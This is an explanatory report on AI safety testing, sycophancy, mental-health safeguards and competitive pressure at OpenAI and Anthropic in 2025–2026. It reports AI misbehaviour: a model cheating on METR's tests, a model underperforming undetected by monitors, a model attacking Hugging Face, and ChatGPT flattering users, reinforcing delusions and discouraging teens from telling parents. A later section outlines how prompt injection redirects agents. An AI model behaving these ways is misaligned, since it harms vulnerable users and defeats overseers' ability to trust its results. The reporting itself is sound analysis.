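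SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse, CyberScoop reported. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding such problems. But when GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT in May, VentureBeat reported that it scored 0.96 for resisting jailbreak prompts written by people and only 0.23 on an academic jailbreak test called StrongReject. Those results would probably have been useful to developers who had been building on the model since April.

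Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published its model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Google called the March release "experimental", much as it had called Bard an experiment.

When a company publishes a model card after launch, nobody outside the company can point out a gap in the testing before people start relying on the model. The delay doesn't prove that the tests themselves were late or poor.

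### DeepSeek's surprise success

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* (Goldman, 2025) reports that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 and that DeepSeek claimed it cost far less to develop. It is unclear whether R1 also exceeded DeepSeek's own forecasts, but OpenAI now had to respond to a competitor's unexpected success, much as Google had after ChatGPT.

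Altman called R1 impressive and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", as quoted in Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*. He didn't name the releases or mention safety checks, and he said OpenAI would mostly continue with its research plans.

OpenAI released o3-mini at the end of January 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1, but had planned the release before R1 came out. In December, OpenAI had said that the model could be out by the end of January, once outside researchers had tested it. On 17 January, days before R1's release, Altman thanked the outside testers and promised to release o3-mini in about two weeks, according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*.

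GPT-4.5 followed in February, and METR received an earlier version of it only a week before release. METR had even less time with o1-preview, by a day, months before anyone was worried about R1. DeepSeek may well have made OpenAI more impatient, but Altman's promise is the only direct evidence of an effect, and no one has identified a safety test that OpenAI shortened in response to DeepSeek.

### The framework's clause on competitors

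Eleven weeks after Altman's post, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to the Preparedness Framework. It applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. These are the framework's two danger levels: a High model could significantly worsen existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could create new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

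If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of risk, on these conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this.

The reasoning is that OpenAI prevents little by refusing to help terrorists if they can already get help from another company's unguarded model. The argument is reasonable for determined attackers, who will find the other model anyway. It is weaker for harms that grow with the number of users, as was OpenAI's case for releasing ChatGPT in 2022.

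Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said competitive pressure, not safety, governed the company's decisions. OpenAI included the third condition to avoid such a race. But that condition only keeps OpenAI safer than its least careful competitor, so the minimum level of safety it requires falls whenever that competitor becomes less careful. Avoiding a race therefore depends mostly on the first condition, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition.

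Both the old and new versions of OpenAI's policy let it release a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards reduced the risk enough. The old limit of "medium" risk applied to a model's score after safeguards, so the change was smaller than Goldman and Kahn's report suggests. They wrote that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above that limit and would now release High ones with safeguards. A clearer reduction is that OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their power to persuade and manipulate people, a risk it now handles through usage rules and monitoring. One outside safety researcher thought this reasonable because persuasion is hard to test in advance.

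OpenAI adopted the clause after the short tests of GPT-4o and the ones the *Financial Times* described, so it can't explain them. The clause concerns safeguards and doesn't mention testing time. It is good evidence that OpenAI was thinking about competitors' behaviour when it revised its safety rules, but it does little to show that ChatGPT's popularity weakened those rules.

### Efficiency or haste

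OpenAI defends faster testing on the grounds that models now improve more often, sometimes without a major new training run. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a growing set of automated tests that could keep up with this pace, with in-depth expert reviews to check that they measure the right things. TechCrunch (2025) reported that OpenAI was relying more on automation to speed up product development. Under the framework, a model adapted from one OpenAI has already cleared usually needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think its abilities have grown significantly.

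Much of this is sensible, because months of expert work on every small update would leave less time for the models that most need it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the revised framework overall but criticised OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Small updates can go wrong in ways no one has written a test for, as OpenAI found that same month when one made GPT-4o flatter its users.

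The best way to tell whether shorter testing is efficient or rushed would be to test the same model for both a short and a long period. If OpenAI kept testing a model for three months after launch and found nothing serious that the first week had missed, a week would look adequate for similar models. Companies could also publish the dates on which testers received the final version, reported their results and learned of the launch decision. Staff hours matter too, since twenty testers can do in one week what two can do in ten, if they can divide up the work.

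It would also help to know how often safety tests delay launches. In the summer of 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's open model, which anyone would be able to download, for more safety tests. He said he didn't know how long they would take. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, according to Samaa TV. OpenAI could evidently delay a launch for safety, at least when it couldn't correct a mistake later.

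### Testing in 2026

More access did not always produce a clear answer. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without its usual restrictions, and the model's raw reasoning. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR (2026) considered none of its figures robust. It also warned that future models might learn to hide bad behaviour from OpenAI's monitoring. According to METR, traditional tests before release could not rule this out because they are done without deep access to a company's internal systems.

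OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the Trump administration's request, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026). In August, OpenAI judged that an unreleased model, Astra, presented a Critical cybersecurity risk, a level at which its own rules committed it to pausing development. Fortune (2026) reported that the resulting two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. The company also cited an attack by another of its models on the AI company Hugging Face.

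OpenAI now does some of its testing much earlier. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on launch day, Astra had to pass alignment tests and a period of restricted use before employees could use it widely. OpenAI also found that Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected by monitors. Longer testing would not necessarily solve that problem.

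Outside evaluation is also becoming part of the law. The EU's code of practice includes it, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. But most outside evaluators still can't examine developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). METR has begun assessing risks periodically as well as model by model, and a periodic review doesn't have to fit into the last week before a launch. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists exercises in February to March and August to October 2026.

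## Safety work on sycophancy, mental health and teenage users, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and began withdrawing it within four days. About 500 million people were using the chatbot every week, and many had started asking it for deeply personal advice. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The update, followed by lawsuits over users' deaths, made it urgent for OpenAI's safety staff to consider how ChatGPT might harm the people who trusted it.

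### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. The model in this case was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already updated several times since May 2024 to improve its personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers train the model with a method similar to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

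The April update combined several changes that had looked good individually, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Some involved fresher data and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and another added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

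An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 out of 10 and a flattering one 6, while users give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If user ratings count for 30%, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.1 to 6.9. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, and training will push the model towards flattery. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

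User ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they record what someone felt just after reading an answer. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed its focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI said that besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder, according to a Bloomberg example in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

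### The testers who thought something was off

OpenAI ran its usual checks before the launch. Automated tests of the model's behaviour "generally looked good". In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it.

Experienced staff who talk to each new model before its release were less sure. Some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for it. Employees had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

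The company relied on its good numbers despite a few people's unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a particularly poor check for sycophancy because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the training. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on these ratings whether or not its answers are good for users.

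The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then announced new rules for launches:

- OpenAI can block a launch over a model's personality, reliability, deception or made-up answers, even if user ratings are good and the only evidence against it is testers' judgement.
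- Tests for sycophancy become part of the launch process.
- Some updates may go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first rule directly addresses what went wrong in April. It is harder to judge whether the explanation behind the rule is complete, because both accounts come from OpenAI, which did not publish its test results or say how many testers had objected.

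*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside critique, called the first account "paper thin". It cited a *Rolling Stone* article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and argued that this began before April and that the update made it much worse. If so, a milder form of the problem remained after the rollback.

### Safeguards that weakened in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The company also began reminding users to take breaks during long sessions.

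OpenAI made a fuller admission on 26 August 2025 in *Helping people when they need it most*. The company said that since early 2023 it had trained its models to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to respond with empathy, but that these safeguards worked best in short exchanges. In a long conversation, the model might correctly suggest a crisis line at first and then, after many messages, give an answer that broke its rules. The filters meant to block harmful answers also sometimes failed, usually because they rated the content as less serious than it was.

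Tests that score a single answer can't detect a safeguard that fails after a hundred messages, so OpenAI had to build tests from whole conversations. It was still working on them in 2026. That February it described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, and later in the year it called recognising risk that only becomes clear over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

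Psychiatric Times' *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025) welcomed the August statement but doubted the company's sincerity, given its record of putting profit before safety. The headline overstates what OpenAI had admitted, which was that its safeguards sometimes failed people in distress, not that ChatGPT made them ill.

### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates how often conversations involve possible psychosis or mania, suicidal planning or intent, or unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. It also reports how much a new version of GPT-5, in use since 3 October, improved ChatGPT's answers in those conversations.

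| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in unwanted answers in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in unwanted answers as graded by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test score, August version to October version | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

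Each week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations that included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With the 100,000 users that OpenAI had prepared for in 2022, the same rate would have meant 150 people, few enough for a small team to read all their conversations.

OpenAI made the estimates by writing detailed guides to the warning signs, having outside clinicians review them, and looking for the signs in real conversations. It warned that the results could change a lot as its methods improve, because rare events are hard to count. Suppose 1,000 out of a million users are in crisis, and a detector finds 800 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It will miss 200 people in crisis and flag 999 who are not, so more than half its alarms will be false.

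OpenAI said it had to tolerate some false alarms to find enough of the real cases, so the estimates may be too high. The suicide figure for users may also be too low, because it includes only explicit signs and people often hide suicidal thoughts. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

The estimates also can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's mental health worse. Any service with 800 million users will have many who are in crisis. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to follow similar people who did and didn't use it.

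### How OpenAI tested the new answers

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the October update, some by writing ideal answers to difficult messages and others by rating the models' answers for safety. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers from the new and older models and found 39% to 52% fewer unwanted answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. These reviewers agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of the ratings.

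The automated tests show much larger gains. On emotional reliance, for example, the failure rate fell from 50% to 3%, a drop of 94%, while the clinicians found a drop of 42%. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5. The automated scores also deserve less trust, because another AI model did the grading and OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to measure it.

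The choice of test cases also favoured the new version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests around cases its existing models were handling badly. Older models were therefore bound to score poorly, and their low scores are weak evidence of how they performed in ordinary conversations.

The addendum shows that OpenAI's new tests for emotional reliance and for psychosis or mania did not exist when it launched the August version of GPT-5. Three months before that launch, the company had promised to take behaviour more seriously in launch decisions. It added both subjects to its standard safety tests only in October. OpenAI had measured some progress by August, reporting that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor answers in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o.

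### Protections for teenagers

OpenAI had also treated teenagers much like adults. It said in August 2025 that it had historically defined one ideal way for its models to behave with all users, and had added protections for people under 18 only as ChatGPT grew.

When researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds that year, ChatGPT usually warned them against risky behaviour but then gave them detailed, personal plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026). Ortutay also cites a survey by Common Sense Media, a children's media group, which found that more than 70% of American teenagers had used AI chatbots for companionship. Sam Altman called emotional overreliance a "really common thing" among young people.

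On 2 September OpenAI announced a 120-day plan that included sending sensitive conversations to reasoning models (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). It introduced parental controls on 29 September. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress.

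These controls only work if OpenAI knows which users are teenagers. In January 2026 it began using a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the model's signals, which include how long the account has existed, the times of day the person is active and the age they gave. If the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the teenage protections, and an adult can remove them by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company.

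OpenAI's age prediction system will misclassify some adults, who will be asked to give up some privacy. OpenAI accepted this tradeoff in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), writing that it puts teenagers' safety "ahead of privacy and freedom" when the principles conflict. It did not publish an error rate with the January announcement, so outsiders could not tell how many teenagers the system would miss.

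OpenAI also had a commercial reason to separate adults from children. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the company was preparing to allow adult content on ChatGPT, which it could hardly do without a way to keep children out.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that this version should avoid romantic language, should not foster emotional dependence and should never suggest that it is conscious or can feel. Much of the announcement is about homework. If a teenager seems to want ready-made answers, ChatGPT can suggest working through the problem in steps. OpenAI also began publishing results of tests specific to under-18s in its system cards, which should make it easier to see whether the protections improve.

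### The people who did the work

Much of this research came from Model Policy, a team Andrea Vallone founded during three years at OpenAI. Vallone spent the final year there leading research on how a model should respond to signs of emotional dependence or mental illness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

In January 2026 Vallone moved to Anthropic. Two people familiar with the move told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. The report, carried by the Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, listed Vallone among several senior staff who left over OpenAI's growing focus on ChatGPT.

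"Impossible" could mean that the team had too few people, that other parts of the company wanted a more engaging product, or that no one knows how to do this for hundreds of millions of strangers. The anonymous sources did not explain which, and Vallone did not comment. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected the wider criticism and said that long-term research still received most of the company's computing power, but this does not show whether Vallone's team had what it needed.

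OpenAI had a conflict of interest, at least on paper. A leaked company strategy document from January 2025 treated "interactions with real people" as part of ChatGPT's competition, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. That August, OpenAI said that its goal "isn't to hold people's attention". A company can hold both views, but the strategy document would have discouraged a team trying to stop people from replacing their friends with a chatbot.

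Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in mid-2025, wrote that many people there were building safety systems, more than outsiders would guess from reading the company's critics. Most of the work he saw concerned practical risks such as hate speech, abuse, political manipulation, biological weapons, self-harm and attacks that trick a model with hidden instructions. He saw less work on theoretical risks, such as AI systems that seek power or rapidly improve themselves, though some people worked on those.

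French-Owen gave this account under his own name and wasn't complaining about safety, which makes it more credible. But he was one engineer describing what he saw, and he gave no staff numbers or comparison with earlier years. His account supports the idea that products determined most of the safety agenda by 2025, but it doesn't show that staff had moved from long-term research to product-driven safety work. He also said that OpenAI left most of its safety work unpublished, which partly explains why so little research on these harms is public.

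Vallone now reports at Anthropic to Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 complaining that products had come before safety. His alignment team hired her after she had led OpenAI's work on emotional dependence, which suggests that he doesn't see the subject as a distraction from longer-term problems.

### What the lawsuits changed

Both concern for users and fear of lawsuits could explain all this work. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They say ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods in the last months of his life. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025) notes that the controls came after their lawsuit.

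More cases followed, and by February 2026 a California court had combined some of them into one proceeding. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asked people to reserve judgement because first filings often leave out many of the facts.

State governments also sued OpenAI in 2026. Florida did so in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust and then abusing that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reported that prosecutors called this a "reckless pursuit of profit". Arizona also alleged that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents or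 friends what they have told it, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

The states are relying on consumer protection law, which forbids companies from selling a dangerous product while telling the public it is safe. New Mexico used the same approach against Meta and won $942 million, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states want money and changes to ChatGPT. Although their complaint is about the chatbot's advice to teenagers, they are also asking the courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

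OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry. It told Levy that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. The average isn't very reassuring, because the lawsuits are about unusual users. Platformer expects OpenAI to argue in court that the people who came to harm were already in crisis and that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers as speech.

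OpenAI said in May 2025 that personal advice would become a bigger part of its safety work, and it introduced break reminders before the Raine family sued, so lawsuits don't explain why the work began. They probably do explain some of its speed. OpenAI wrote in late August that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to publish its plans earlier than intended, and parental controls arrived about a month later. It said this work was already under way, which may be true, but it had offered ChatGPT to teenagers for well over two years without such controls.

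The October 2026 suits came too late to have caused any of these protections, including ChatGPT for Teens. But ChatGPT for Teens launched two months after Florida's suit and in the same month as Meta's settlement over children's safety, worth up to $18 billion, so OpenAI's lawyers had good reason to welcome the launch.

### Did learning from release work?

In 2025, OpenAI restated its case for gradual release, writing that it treats safety as a science, "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles".

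Real use taught OpenAI things that its tests had missed and that a laboratory would have struggled to anticipate in full. The April sycophancy appeared only when OpenAI combined several changes, and the company recognised the problem only after watching real users for two days. OpenAI also said that a year earlier it had not seen as many people asking for deeply personal advice. It had learned over time that safeguards can fail in long conversations, and it wrote tests for this based on real-world scenarios.

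But many of these problems were not new. OpenAI's researchers had warned in 2022 about models that flatter users and products designed to keep people using them. Its staff were already discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o and studying emotional reliance before the April 2025 update. The watchdog's researchers found dangerous advice for teenagers by pretending to be 13, a test OpenAI could have run before any release. Mass use mainly provided figures on how common these problems were and created public pressure to address them, which made them a higher priority.

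Once OpenAI had tests for psychosis and mania, ChatGPT's score on them rose from 27% to 92% between two versions released seven weeks apart. Even if the choice of cases exaggerates the gain, the improvement suggests that progress required attention more than a scientific discovery.

Gradual release also failed in April. OpenAI tried the update on a small group first, and released it to everyone because the group liked it. Small trials work well for faults that annoy people, such as crashes or wrong answers they can recognise, but badly for flattery, because the people it affects may be the least likely to complain.

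Adam Raine died in April 2025. His parents' claims cover the months before his death, so the April update can't be the main cause of the harm they allege. Four months after he died, OpenAI publicly explained that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The courts have yet to decide what part ChatGPT played.

*A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar objection about much more powerful systems. MIRI is a nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. It argues that developers should wait until they know how to prevent that, and that scientists can test theories and make predictions in the meantime without building ever stronger models. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o because users and staff noticed the flattery within days. A more capable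 system that had learned to please its evaluators would also get good ratings and might be much harder to catch.

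## Claude Code's unexpected growth and Anthropic's priorities, 2025 to 2026

Several former employees said in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take AI safety seriously enough. Some also cited personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. By 2026 Anthropic had a surprise success, the programming tool Claude Code, and a chip shortage much like the one OpenAI faced after releasing ChatGPT. If the founders' intentions make a difference, their effect should show in how Anthropic handled the same pressure.

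### From side project to product

Claude Code began as a side project by Boris Cherny, who worked in an experimental division of Anthropic. For months, engineers across the company took it up in large numbers. Cherny told Bloomberg that Amodei asked him, "are you forcing engineers to use this? Why is everyone using it?" (*The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut*, 2026).

Claude Code reads the existing code, plans a series of changes, makes them with programming tools and checks the result. The programmer sets the goal and decides which changes to keep. Systems that act this way are called agents. An ordinary chatbot suggests code and leaves the programmer to try it out.

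Anthropic launched Claude Code publicly in mid-2025. Its annualized revenue reached $1 billion within six months and exceeded $2.5 billion by February 2026, VentureBeat reported. *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026) describes people who had never programmed using it to file taxes and monitor tomato plants. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, a version for non-programmers, which Cherny's team had built in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. OpenAI and Google responded by putting more researchers and chips into coding.

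In February 2026, Claude Code brought in about 18% of Anthropic's $14 billion run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled to a full year), so VentureBeat overstated its role in calling the company's growth, to a remarkable degree, "a single-product story." Other customers also pay to use Claude for programming through their own software, so coding as a whole probably brought in a good deal more than 18%. Still, Claude Code alone can't explain the chip shortage.

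### How far the plan missed

In May 2026 Amodei told a developer conference that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth a year but had seen 80-fold growth, "and so that is the reason we have had difficulties with compute". The plan was reasonable because run-rate revenue had grown roughly tenfold in each of the previous two years, from $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion that December and about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Run-rate revenue then jumped to $19 billion in March 2026 and $30 billion in April.

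The figure of 80 describes one quarter's growth as if it had continued all year. At a constant rate, quarterly growth is the fourth root of annual growth, so 10 times a year is about 1.8 times a quarter, and 80 times a year is about 3 times a quarter.

| Time at these rates | Planned growth | Growth at the actual rate | Demand compared with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.8 times | 3.0 times | 1.7 times |
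| Two quarters | 3.2 times | 8.9 times | 2.8 times |
| One year | 10 times | 80 times | 8 times |

Only the first row shows what happened. VentureBeat wrote that growth was eight times what Anthropic had forecast, but that compares yearly growth rates. By the end of the quarter, demand was about 1.7 times as high as planned. A company that had bought exactly enough chips for its plan could have served about 60% of its customers' requests, unless it found ways to serve more with the same chips.

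Growth then slowed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, about 45% more than in the second quarter. The plan had assumed growth of about 78% a quarter. But Anthropic was still well ahead of the plan. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $67 billion a year, about 1.8 times what tenfold annual growth from $9 billion would have produced by the middle of that quarter.

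These figures are approximate. OpenAI has argued internally that Anthropic's $30 billion figure was about $8 billion too high because of how Anthropic counts sales through Amazon and Google. Correcting for that would change the estimated size of the business more than its growth rate.

Anthropic's forecast was off by a much smaller ratio than OpenAI's for ChatGPT, which reached ten times the highest forecast within five days. But by 2026 the chips Anthropic lacked cost billions of dollars, and most of the new capacity it had ordered wasn't due until late 2026 or early 2027.

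### Unreliable service and expensive chips

Customers noticed the shortage, and in April 2026 Anthropic said that demand had put "inevitable strain on our infrastructure" and had affected reliability and performance, particularly at peak hours. Claude Code also worked badly for several weeks that spring, which Anthropic attributed to three bugs that its internal tests had missed. The bugs may have been unrelated to the shortage, although a company growing this fast has less time to find them.

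Anthropic's quickest remedy was to rent chips from Elon Musk, who had said the company was "doomed to become the opposite of its name". In May it agreed to use all of the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which belongs to Musk's company SpaceX and has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Musk's AI company had built more capacity than its chatbot Grok needed.

Anthropic could afford the extra chips. Mowshowitz reported that its adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter, meaning it kept about $11 of every $100 in revenue after most running costs.

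### Who got the chips and the staff

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, so some of its spending is now on record. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). R&D World puts its research and development spending for the same six months at $9.74 billion. The two amounts probably overlap, because research also requires compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI.

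These figures suggest that research as a whole kept plenty of money during the shortage, but they don't show how Anthropic divided its chips between customers, model research and safety. Research and development includes building stronger models, so safety's share of that total could have risen or fallen. Anthropic also has no known equivalent of OpenAI's 20% pledge to be measured against.

The staff figures have the same gap, because Nolan's article gives no count of safety staff. Anthropic grew from roughly 50 people in the summer of 2022 to more than 5,000 in November 2026. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan anonymously that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew, though culture is hard to measure. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic still aims to build AI that puts safety and people first.

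More than 100 technical employees at Anthropic moved to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in late 2026, according to a TechCrunch report cited in AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026). That is about 2% of the company, though a larger share of its technical staff, and more than three times the number of alignment researchers Hilton counted at OpenAI in 2022.

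### Safety work on coding agents

Claude Code and Cowork made defending against prompt injection much more urgent. In this attack, someone hides instructions in the web pages, files or messages that an agent reads while it works. The attack works because the model receives these instructions and its user's as the same kind of text and may not be able to tell them apart. It is more dangerous against an agent than a chatbot because an agent can carry out the instructions, for example by sending the user's files to a stranger, while a chatbot can only give a bad answer.

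Anthropic runs Cowork inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that limits what the agent can reach. After a user accidentally deleted some files, the company also added protection against deletion. At Cowork's launch, it warned that agent safety was "still an active area of development in the industry".

Cherny said Anthropic offered its agent to technical users first, then to everyone else, which follows OpenAI's old argument for gradual release. This order was sensible because programmers are more likely to notice when an agent does something strange. But the protection against deletion came after the accident, and a week and a half is a short time to build a product that can act on someone's computer.

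The product clearly caused this shift, since prompt injection matters far more when a model can act. It also made an older research question a practical one for Anthropic's own staff. In 2022, OpenAI's alignment researchers had worried that people would be unable to check an AI system's work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. The paper was published on Anthropic's website, and the company has an interest in showing how much its product can do, but the finding about unread output isn't flattering.

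### The revised Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must have in place as its models become more dangerous. The 2026 revision notes that models can now write and run code, use computers and take many steps on their own, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). In it, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, with room for outside review. The company also warns that some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible unless the industry acts together.

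The warning is probably true. Anthropic can protect its own model from thieves and terrorists, but it can't stop them from using another company's. However, a company that makes a safeguard depend on its competitors has an excuse to drop the safeguard whenever they refuse to act. OpenAI's 2025 clause on competitors has the same weakness.

Mowshowitz found similar reasoning in the company's share filing. He concluded that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but wouldn't slow down on its own. He also thought the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

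Little connects the revision to Claude Code. The policy mentions the abilities Claude Code depends on, but its argument about collective action concerns competitors and would apply equally to a company whose product had failed.

### Interpretability work on current models

A successful product could also pull interpretability researchers away from basic science and towards the models their company sells. Anthropic's interpretability team did some work of this kind when the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The team studied evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

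But researchers can have other reasons to study current models. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described his team's turn to "a more pragmatic vision" in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now prefers tasks that address safety problems and can be tested on today's models. Nanda presented the change as a way for interpretability to have more impact, and named Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness as one of his influences. His team doesn't work for Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, so a hit product isn't needed to explain this kind of shift.

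### Researchers who left and joined

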